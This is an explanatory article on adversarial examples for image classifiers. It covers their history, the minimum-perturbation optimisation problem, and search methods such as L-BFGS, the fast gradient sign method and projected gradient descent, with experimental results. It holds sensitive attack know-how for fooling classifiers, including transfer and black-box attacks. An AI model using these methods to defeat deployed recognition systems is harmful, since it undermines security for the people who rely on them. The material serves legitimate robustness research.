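# Adversarial examples as input optimisation: the smallest image change that alters a classifier's output

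## Image classifiers, pixel gradients and how adversarial examples were found

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered by optimisation so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. In the original sense of the term, the change is too small for a person to see. For example, the network labels an altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich, although the photograph looks unchanged to a person. To make the alteration, a computer calculates how the network's output depends on each pixel, then shifts the pixels a little at a time until the label changes. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly for what they may reveal about how image classifiers arrive at their labels.

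### Images as points in a space

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wrote an image as a vector x of m pixel values, each between 0 and 1, as does most later work. Every possible image of a given size is then a point in m-dimensional space. Altering an image means moving from x to another point, x + r, where the perturbation r is the vector of changes to the pixel values.

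Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, so they keep nothing finer than 1/255 of the range. An optimiser that works with real numbers can therefore find a perturbation so small that it disappears when the image is saved.

Many experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of grey handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, so m is only 784. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels, with m = 3,072. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and m is typically 150,528 for networks that work on it. Some of its classes are obscure. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of the dhole, an Asian wild dog that people don't necessarily recognise, so claims that a network has "human-level"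 accuracy on ImageNet need some care. Results are also hard to carry from one collection to another, because the same change per pixel adds up to a much longer arrow when m is larger.

### From pixels to a label

The classifier is a function that takes the vector x and returns one number for each class, called the class score or logit. The label is the class with the highest score. Karpathy's *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes an image network as a differentiable function from pixel values to class scores. Because the function is differentiable, one can calculate for any image how fast each score would rise or fall if one pixel value changed slightly.

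A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score of class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network has three classes and gives a picture of a bus the scores 5 for "bus", 3 for "ostrich" and 1 for "cat". The probabilities come to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label stays "bus" until some other score overtakes the first. Here "ostrich" has a gap of 2 to close.

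The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. For the bus picture, the loss is about 0.14 if the given label is "bus" and about 2.14 if it is "ostrich". Finding adversarial examples relies on being able to calculate the loss for any label, right or wrong.

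### The same derivative, taken two ways

A network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. Training means choosing them. A program shows the network labelled images, computes the loss L, and computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, that is, the rate at which L changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

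w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η a small step size. The images stay as they are, and over many repetitions the weights settle at values that give mostly correct labels.

Input optimisation swaps the two roles. The weights of a finished network stay fixed, and the program takes the gradient with respect to the pixels:

x ← x − η · ∂L/∂x

The input gradient, ∂L/∂x, is an array the size of the image, with one entry for each pixel value. If an entry is −0.2, raising that pixel value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002. Because a change to one pixel has so little effect, the program changes all of them at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

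Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradient, works backwards from the loss through the layers of the network. Continuing one step further, to the input, gives the pixel gradient as well, so anyone who can train a network can compute it with the same algorithm. The lecture slides *Attacking Neural Networks* class most attack methods as gradient-based optimisation of this kind.

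The result depends on which label is used in the loss. A targeted search lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, such as "ostrich", which moves a picture of a bus towards that label. An untargeted search uses the correct label, "bus", and reverses the sign to raise the loss, so the picture moves towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with face recognition at the door of a secure building, where an intruder needs the system to mistake him for a person with access, not just for somebody else. An OpenAI blog post explains a targeted search that starts from a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in the space of pictures that raises the probability of "cat", and moves the picture slightly in that direction.

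The input gradient is accurate only near the image used to compute it. The gradient changes as the pixels change, so a long step in the initial direction can fail to change the output as predicted. Most methods therefore take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 so that the result remains an image.

### Measuring the distance to a wrong label

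A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where the label switches and the two highest scores are equal. An image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. The central question about adversarial examples is how small that change can be for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network. Answering it requires first choosing how to measure the size of a change.

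Mathematicians measure the size of a vector with a norm, and four of them are common in this field. L0 counts the pixel values that change at all. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders, as a little arithmetic on a 150,528-value image shows:

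| Norm | One value changes by 0.5 | Every value changes by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 150,528 |
| L1 | 0.5 | about 590 |
| L2 | 0.5 | about 1.52 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | about 0.004 |

The single altered value is the smaller perturbation under the first three norms, but under L-infinity it is more than a hundred times larger than the other. The smallest change that alters the label therefore depends on which norm is used.

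### How much the searcher knows

Computing an input gradient requires access to the network itself, which the security literature calls the white-box case. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) define this case as full knowledge of the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, and recommend it for worst-case tests. In the black-box case, the attacker has no access to the weights and can at most submit images and read the outputs. In the intermediate case, which they call grey-box, the attacker knows what kind of network it is, collects similar data, trains a substitute and computes gradients on that. The substitute is useful because adversarial examples made for one network tend to work on another, a property called transfer.

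Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for attacks with quite different amounts of access, and asks researchers to specify how much the attacker has. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels, and can guess from the task roughly what the training images looked like. An attack can still succeed with limited access. According to Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and the US Army Research Laboratory attacked an image classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind without using its internal design, and got wrong labels up to 84.24% of the time.

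The distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one depends on the network and the starting image, not on what an attacker knows. The white-box case is therefore the one to study when measuring that distance, since an attacker's ignorance only makes the nearest misclassified image harder to find.

### How the phenomenon came to light

Deliberate evasion of classifiers predates the current generation of neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and used the total to classify a message. A few well-chosen edits could get a message through and leave it readable. Spammers did much the same in practice, misspelling the words that counted against them and adding harmless ones.

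In 2013, two groups extended this work to gradients and neural networks at about the same time. Battista Biggio and colleagues published *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which treated evasion as an optimisation problem and solved it with gradients, for neural networks among other classifiers. Szegedy's group, at Google and elsewhere, altered images in ways people could not see to change the output of networks trained on ImageNet. Many papers date the Google work to 2014, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began then. Biggio has a stake in the question, but Goodfellow, a co-author of the Google work, also describes the two discoveries as concurrent and Biggio's as the earlier in print.

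Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on 21 December 2013, but Szegedy said in an interview with the company Scale AI that he had discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper about "blind spots" in neural networks, and he blamed the delay on laziness. Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on assorted oddities of neural networks. Several contributors withdrew their parts as not interesting enough, leaving a paper mostly about adversarial examples with a vague title. One other oddity remained. In the paper's tests, single units in a network's upper layers were no more distinctive than random mixtures of those units.

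In the journalist's slightly different account in Popular Science, the Google team made the discovery in 2012 but waited until 2014 to publish because they wanted to rule out an anomaly. Szegedy's own date seems more reliable, though he was recalling it years later. Goodfellow's earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network researcher in Montreal, which fits either date.

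How Szegedy came across the effect is less certain. In the version that circulates in lecture notes, he wanted to understand how an accurate image classifier worked. He took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the probability of another class, expecting to see the first object turn into the second. The label changed but the picture looked the same, which at first suggests a bug in the code.

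Part of this account is well supported. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that the first adversarial examples came from using gradients to perturb a natural image to maximise the probability of a specific class. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) includes a slide headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". Only the lecture notes give the motive, since Szegedy did not go into it in the interview. The motive is plausible because much the same procedure can generate pictures of what a network has learnt about a class.

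The paper drew attention partly because of its timing. Goodfellow argues that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that hardly anyone was interested in another way to cause them. Then networks began to match people on several benchmarks, and their remaining errors became surprising. Those benchmarks test a network on images drawn independently from the same source as its training images. Optimising pixels is a direct search for failures outside that source, so a network can score very well on a benchmark even though a tiny change to almost any image it classifies correctly would cause a misclassification.

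Goodfellow says that he coined the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper. He has since come to prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attempt fails. His photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", qualifies because he had looked for a setting that would confuse the model. Work on minimal perturbations has mostly kept to small changes because a small enough change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Researchers can then count a network's errors on millions of altered images without asking anyone to look at them.

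## Finding the smallest perturbation as an optimisation problem

In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image to a photograph that a network gives some other, chosen label. Write f for the classifier, which takes an image x of m pixel values and returns one of k labels, and let l be a label that f doesn't give to x. The problem is then to find the perturbation r that solves

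minimise ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = l

and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first line is the objective, which is to minimise the Euclidean length of the perturbation r. The second requires the network to give the altered image the label l. The third, called a box constraint, keeps the altered image valid. The only unknowns are the m entries of r. If several such images are equally close to the original, any of them will do.

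Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solved the problem with real numbers and then rounded each pixel value to the nearest of the 256 levels an image file can store. When rounding undid the perturbation, they repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their experiments.

### Why the label constraint is awkward

The second line makes the problem hard to solve with a gradient method. If one gradually changes a picture of a bus into a picture that the network labels "ostrich", the label stays "bus" for a while and then flips. The label's rate of change is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where the label jumps, so a gradient method cannot use it to choose a direction.

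The class scores do change gradually, and one can write the constraint in terms of them. The network labels an image l when no other score is higher than the score of l, that is, when

max over j ≠ l of zⱼ(x + r) − z_l(x + r) ≤ 0.

Chan (2020) derives this form in lecture slides on adversarial attacks. For the bus picture that scores 5 for "bus" and 3 for "ostrich", the left-hand side starts at 2, the difference between the two scores, and the search has to reduce it to 0.

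This gives the search a direction, but the problem is still hard. In a deep network, the scores are complicated functions of the pixels, and the region of images labelled l can have an irregular boundary. A search that follows gradients may stop at a point on that boundary that is closer to x than the points around it but not the closest overall. Szegedy and colleagues described the exact computation as hard in general and used an approximation.

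### Trading size against loss

Their approximation drops the label constraint and adds the loss for label l to the objective:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first term keeps the image close to x, and the second pushes the network's output towards l. The positive constant c sets their relative weight. Both terms have usable gradients, so a general-purpose optimiser can minimise the sum. Szegedy's group used a version of L-BFGS that enforces the box constraint. For each value of c, the optimiser returns one perturbation. One then checks whether the network labels the perturbed image l, and tries another c.

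Since c multiplies the size term, a large c penalises any change heavily, and for a large enough c the best choice is usually to leave the image alone. When c is close to zero, size adds little to the objective, so the optimiser will make a large change for a slightly lower loss. The smallest successful perturbation should therefore come from the largest c that still yields the label l.

A short argument confirms this. Let r₁ be the best perturbation for c₁ and r₂ the best for a larger constant c₂, and write L₁ and L₂ for the losses they reach. Because each is the best for its own constant,

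c₁|r₁| + L₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + L₂

c₂|r₂| + L₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + L₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0. Since c₂ > c₁, r₂ cannot be longer than r₁. Raising c therefore never lengthens the perturbation, provided that the optimiser finds the best r for each c.

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) described searching for the "minimum c > 0" that gives the label l. Akhtar and Mian's widely used 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, repeated both the formula and the wording. Following that description literally would push c towards zero and produce needlessly large perturbations. The perturbations in the 2013 paper are small, so the program presumably searched correctly and the error is in the text.

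The wording would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). When their constant C is zero, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective. They started with a tiny C and doubled it until the label changed, then repeatedly halved the interval between the last failure and the first success to find the lowest C that works. Carlini and Wagner also multiplied the label term by the constant and looked for the smallest value that succeeds. Anyone comparing papers or reusing code has to check which term the constant multiplies.

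The penalty form can also miss the closest image slightly when there are more than two classes, even if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false minima). The 2013 paper says the penalty form gives the exact answer for any convex loss, but this holds only for two classes, where the label is l whenever the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. With more classes, the loss alone doesn't determine the label. A probability of 0.4 for "ostrich" is the highest if the other classes share the rest evenly, but not if "bus" has 0.5. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so for them the method finds a perturbation that works but may not be the smallest.

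### A chosen wrong label, or any

Szegedy's group posed the targeted problem, in which l is fixed in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, posed the untargeted version, which replaces f(x + r) = l with f(x + r) ≠ f(x). The smallest untargeted perturbation is the shortest of the k − 1 smallest targeted ones, so one could find it by solving the targeted problem for every wrong label. On ImageNet, this means 999 searches per photograph. Tabacof and Valle judged that to be too much computation and drew target labels at random.

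The distance depends heavily on the choice of target label. Carlini and Wagner measured it for the easiest wrong label for each image, a random one, and the hardest. On MNIST digits, with one of their better loss functions, the mean L2 length of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest label, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A reported "minimal" perturbation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for choosing the target.

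A smaller ambiguity concerns images that the network already misclassifies. DeepFool compares the new label with the network's original one, so these images still have a positive distance to a change of label. Many later papers compare the new label with the true one instead, which makes the distance zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change on the 20% of images it gets wrong.

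### The smallest change, or the most damage within a limit

Biggio and colleagues set up their 2013 attack the other way round. They fixed a maximum distance from the original input and looked for the input within it that the classifier would misjudge most confidently. Their reason was practical. An input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can shift the decision threshold a little. For an image classifier, the corresponding problem is

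maximise loss(x + r, y)

subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where y is the correct label and ε is the budget. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes both objectives in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Chan calls them the minimum-distance and maximum-loss attacks, and counts the penalty form as a third version of the same problem.

For a single image, the minimum-norm problem gives a distance. The fixed-budget problem tells the researcher whether a misclassified image exists within one particular distance, and if so, how confidently wrong the network can become. Over a whole test set, the two are closely connected. Suppose that r*(x) is the smallest untargeted perturbation for image x, with length zero if the network already mislabels x. The network labels x correctly under every perturbation within ε exactly when r*(x) is longer than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues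 (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the robust accuracy on N test images accordingly:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with ‖r*(x)‖ > ε) / N.

For example, if five test images have minimal distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, accuracy with no perturbation is 80%, because the classifier already misclassifies one image. Accuracy falls to 60% at ε = 0.3 and 20% at ε = 1. Solving the minimum-norm problem once for each image gives the accuracy at every ε, while a fixed-budget test gives it at only one.

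A search can miss the smallest perturbation, so the distances it returns are upper bounds on the true minimum distances. A curve drawn from them therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is.

Researchers often test networks at a single budget, such as an L2 length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This takes less computation, but the ranking of networks can depend on the budget because their accuracy curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks built to resist adversarial examples. When they varied the L2 budget beyond the standard one, 17 of the networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

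### A classifier for which the answer is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, one can work out the smallest perturbation by hand. Such a classifier computes a single number,

s(x) = w · x + b,

where w holds one weight for each pixel value and b is a constant. It chooses the first class if s is positive and the second if s is negative. If the first class is correct, s(x) is the margin, the amount by which the correct class is ahead.

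A perturbation r changes the margin by w · r, the sum of each pixel change times its weight. To reach the decision boundary, this sum must equal −s(x). The question is how short r can be. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how large the sum can get:

|w · r| ≤ ‖r‖ₚ × ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm applied to the weights is called the dual of the norm applied to the perturbation. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are each other's. Since |w · r| has to be at least s(x), the perturbation can't be shorter than s(x)/‖w‖_q. There is always a perturbation of exactly that length which works, so

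smallest distance = margin / dual norm of the weights.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) includes a proof for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the perturbations have simple forms. Under L2, each pixel value moves in proportion to its weight, r = −s(x) w / ‖w‖₂², which takes x in a straight line to the boundary. Under L-infinity, every pixel value moves by the same amount, s(x)/‖w‖₁, against the sign of its weight. Both perturbations end exactly on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

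For the same classifier with a fixed L-infinity budget of ε, lecture notes from MIT show that the most damaging perturbation moves every value by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. Setting that shift equal to the margin and solving for ε gives the minimal distance.

Suppose an image has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 3. We ignore the limits on pixel values for now. The L1 norm of the weights is 150,528 × 0.01 = 1,505, so the L-infinity distance is 3/1,505, or about 0.002, which is about half a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.88, so the L2 distance is 3/3.88, or about 0.77.

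An image file can't store half a grey level, but changing 76,500 of the values, about half of them, by one whole level each would be enough. Carlini and Wagner did something similar with a real network. They made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level.

A perturbation r with the same L2 length, 0.77, but a random direction barely changes this classifier's score. About half of its entries raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂/√m = 3/388, or about 0.008, compared with a margin of 3. Random noise would have to be 388 times longer to shift the score by 3. Each pixel value would then change by about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy most of the picture.

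The factor of 388 is the square root of the number of pixel values. The square root comes from a line of work that includes *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), which compares the smallest perturbation with the distance to the boundary along one random direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other norms, where the factor also depends on the weights. They also proved a similar relation for non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and found that it accurately predicted the effect of noise on deep networks.

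The linear classifier can also be used to check the direction of the search for c. The loss for the wrong label is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the remaining margin, and the best perturbation for any c lies along the straight line to the boundary. Minimising c‖r‖₂ plus this loss gives the following:

| c | L2 length of r | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | correct |
| 3 | 0.46 | correct |
| 1.9 | 0.78 | wrong |
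| 1 | 1.05 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | wrong |

The label switches at c = 1.94, where the perturbation's length is the exact minimum of 0.77. At c = 0.1 the perturbation is more than twice as long as it needs to be, and it grows as c decreases further.

With more than two classes, the distance to a tie with a wrong class k is the gap between its score and the original class's score, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. The untargeted distance is the smallest of these distances over all wrong classes. The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. In the bus picture, "ostrich" is 2 behind and "cat" is 4 behind. If the dual norm of the weight difference is 2 for "ostrich" and 8 for "cat", the distances are 1 and 0.5, so "cat" is closer. A targeted perturbation may have to be longer, because the chosen class must outscore every other class, not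 only the original one.

High confidence doesn't imply a large distance either. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten multiplies the margin by ten, which pushes the softmax probability of the correct class closer to 1 but doesn't move the decision boundary.

### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues tested their method on networks that are now long out of date. The best known was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They chose photographs at random that AlexNet labelled correctly, and altered each one until it got the label "ostrich". To measure the result they used distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

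distortion = √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n),

where x′ is the altered image and n the number of values. This is the L2 length divided by √n, which allows comparisons between images of different sizes. The mean over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. For an image of 150,528 values, that is an L2 length of about 2.5.

They also tried a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on top of its last layer to tell cars from everything else. Small perturbations made the classifier miss cars it had recognised before. They reported that the method succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks in the study.

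The most detailed measurements are on MNIST, with six small networks. Three were linear and trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty λ that keeps the weights small. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The last was an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reproduce its input, with a classifier on top. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero.

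| Network | Test error | Mean minimal distortion | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Two layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

Linear networks with heavier weight decay had larger minimal perturbations, but they also made many more ordinary errors. The most accurate networks were about as easy to fool as the linear network with light weight decay. All the distortions are roughly ten times larger than the AlexNet figure and can be visible on a plain digit. The paper gives no rule for choosing target labels on MNIST, so its numbers are hard to compare exactly with later ones.

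Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the method with modern software. On a network with two layers of 200 units, the mean distortion over 900 examples was 0.089, compared with 0.065 in 2013. On VGG16, a later ImageNet network than AlexNet, the mean over 112 examples was 0.0107, or about 2.7 grey levels. Both figures are somewhat larger than the originals, but the agreement is reasonable, since the networks and search details differed and a search gives only an upper bound on the smallest distortion.

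Random noise had far less effect, as the linear calculation suggests. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, larger than most of the adversarial distortions, both two-layer networks still labelled every training image tested correctly. At 0.3, their error rates were 5% and 4.3%. Noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits barely readable but still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero.

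Szegedy's group then fed the adversarial examples made for each network to all the others. In this table, rows list the networks used to make the examples, columns list the networks tested on them, and entries are error rates in percent.

| Made for | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | Layers of 100 | Layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
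| Linear 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Layers of 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Layers of 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Error rates of 21 to 25% in the column for the most heavily penalised linear network are little evidence of transfer, because that network gets 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong. The examples that transfer best were made for that network, but their perturbations are also the largest, at 0.14, which probably explains part of their success. The evidence is stronger for the two-layer networks, which made no errors on the unaltered images but misclassified between 2% and 48% of the examples made for other networks.

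Networks trained on the same images might simply share the same quirks. To test this, the group split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, then made adversarial examples from the separate test images. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. Adversarial examples made for the two first-half networks, with distortions of about 0.06, raised the second-half network's error rate to 5.9% and 5.1%, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size.

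At the minimal size, only a few examples transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data. This is expected, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie a little further on. The group then enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1. The network from the second half misclassified 43% and 22% of the enlarged examples made for the two networks from the first half, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. Those two networks misclassified 27% and 50% of the enlarged examples made for the second-half network. An attacker who wants examples to transfer therefore does better with a perturbation somewhat larger than the minimum.

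The group also trained a network with two layers of 100 units on ordinary training data mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. These error rates are for ordinary test digits, and the group did not report whether the trained network was harder to fool.

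## How the smallest perturbation is searched for

Each step of a search changes the pixel values in some direction and by some distance. The input gradient gives the direction but is a poor guide to the distance. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose that distance and how they balance getting a wrong label against keeping the perturbation small. The tools researchers use in 2026 are based on five methods published between 2013 and 2017.

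### L-BFGS with limits on the pixels

Szegedy and colleagues minimised their penalty objective, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno (the L stands for limited memory). Plain gradient descent moves the pixels by a fixed multiple of the gradient, which is too timid where the objective is nearly straight and too bold where it bends sharply. Newton's method corrects for the bending with a table of second derivatives, but for 150,528 pixel values that table would have about 23 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the correction from its last few steps, by comparing how far the pixels moved with how much the gradient changed. Its update is

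x ← x − η H g,

where g is the gradient of the objective, H is the estimated correction, and η is a step length that the program finds by trying several along the same line. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

This works, but slowly, because the program has to repeat the whole minimisation for each value of c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a 2015 laptop at more than 4 seconds for one MNIST digit and, with a larger network, more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture. That is far too slow for training a network on adversarial examples, since training needs huge numbers of them and the old ones need replacing as the network changes.

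### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient computation. They worked with a fixed L-infinity budget, so no pixel value may change by more than ε, and approximated the loss for the correct label y by a straight line:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g · r, where g = ∂loss/∂x.

The first term doesn't depend on r, so the task is to make g · r = Σ gᵢrᵢ as large as possible while every rᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Since the limit applies to each pixel value separately, one can maximise each term of the sum on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is rᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The best perturbation is therefore

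r = ε · sign(g),

which raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁.

An L-infinity limit lets each pixel value change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.0001 moves just as far as one with a gradient of 0.3. An L2 limit applies to the combined change, so moving one pixel value further leaves less room for the others. The same reasoning then gives the perturbation r = εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient and each pixel value moves in proportion to its own gradient.

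The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the picture looked the same. This ε corresponds to one grey level of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's pixel scale.

The same paper gives error rates over whole test sets. Two of the rows refer to maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

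| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which is visible on an MNIST digit, though people can still read the digit easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier that separated threes from sevens, the sign step is exact because the score is linear in the input, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

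A deep network is only approximately linear, but the sign step relies on the linear approximation all the way out to the maximum allowed change, ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some data sets no value of ε made the method fool the network on every image, so they used the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of them. Increasing ε probably fails on some images because the gradient at the original image has little to do with how the network behaves far from that image.

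### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit this version to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. It became the standard fixed-budget search under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD, after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. The update is

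xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∂loss/∂x at xₜ)),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. (The search climbs the loss, so it is descent only on the loss with its sign reversed.)

The L-infinity projection clips each pixel value to within the budget ε of its original value. Suppose a value starts at 0.40, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. If its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, and the projection then undoes every further step up. If the gradient changes sign, later steps move the value back down, a correction that a single sign step can't make. If a perturbation r is longer than ε, the L2 projection multiplies it by ε/‖r‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

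Mądry and colleagues started the search from a random point in the allowed region. To find out how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the region, with angles of nearly 90 degrees between the perturbations. But the losses at these points were almost the same, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

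They acknowledge that a hundred thousand restarts can still miss an isolated peak, but the conjecture has held up fairly well on their own networks. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) lists a published robust accuracy of 89.6% for the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, which the best later attack had lowered to 88.0%. For the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the figures are 44.7% and 44.0%. These results concern the loss inside a region of fixed size. They are less reassuring about searches for the shortest perturbation, because two points with the same loss can lie at different distances from the original image.

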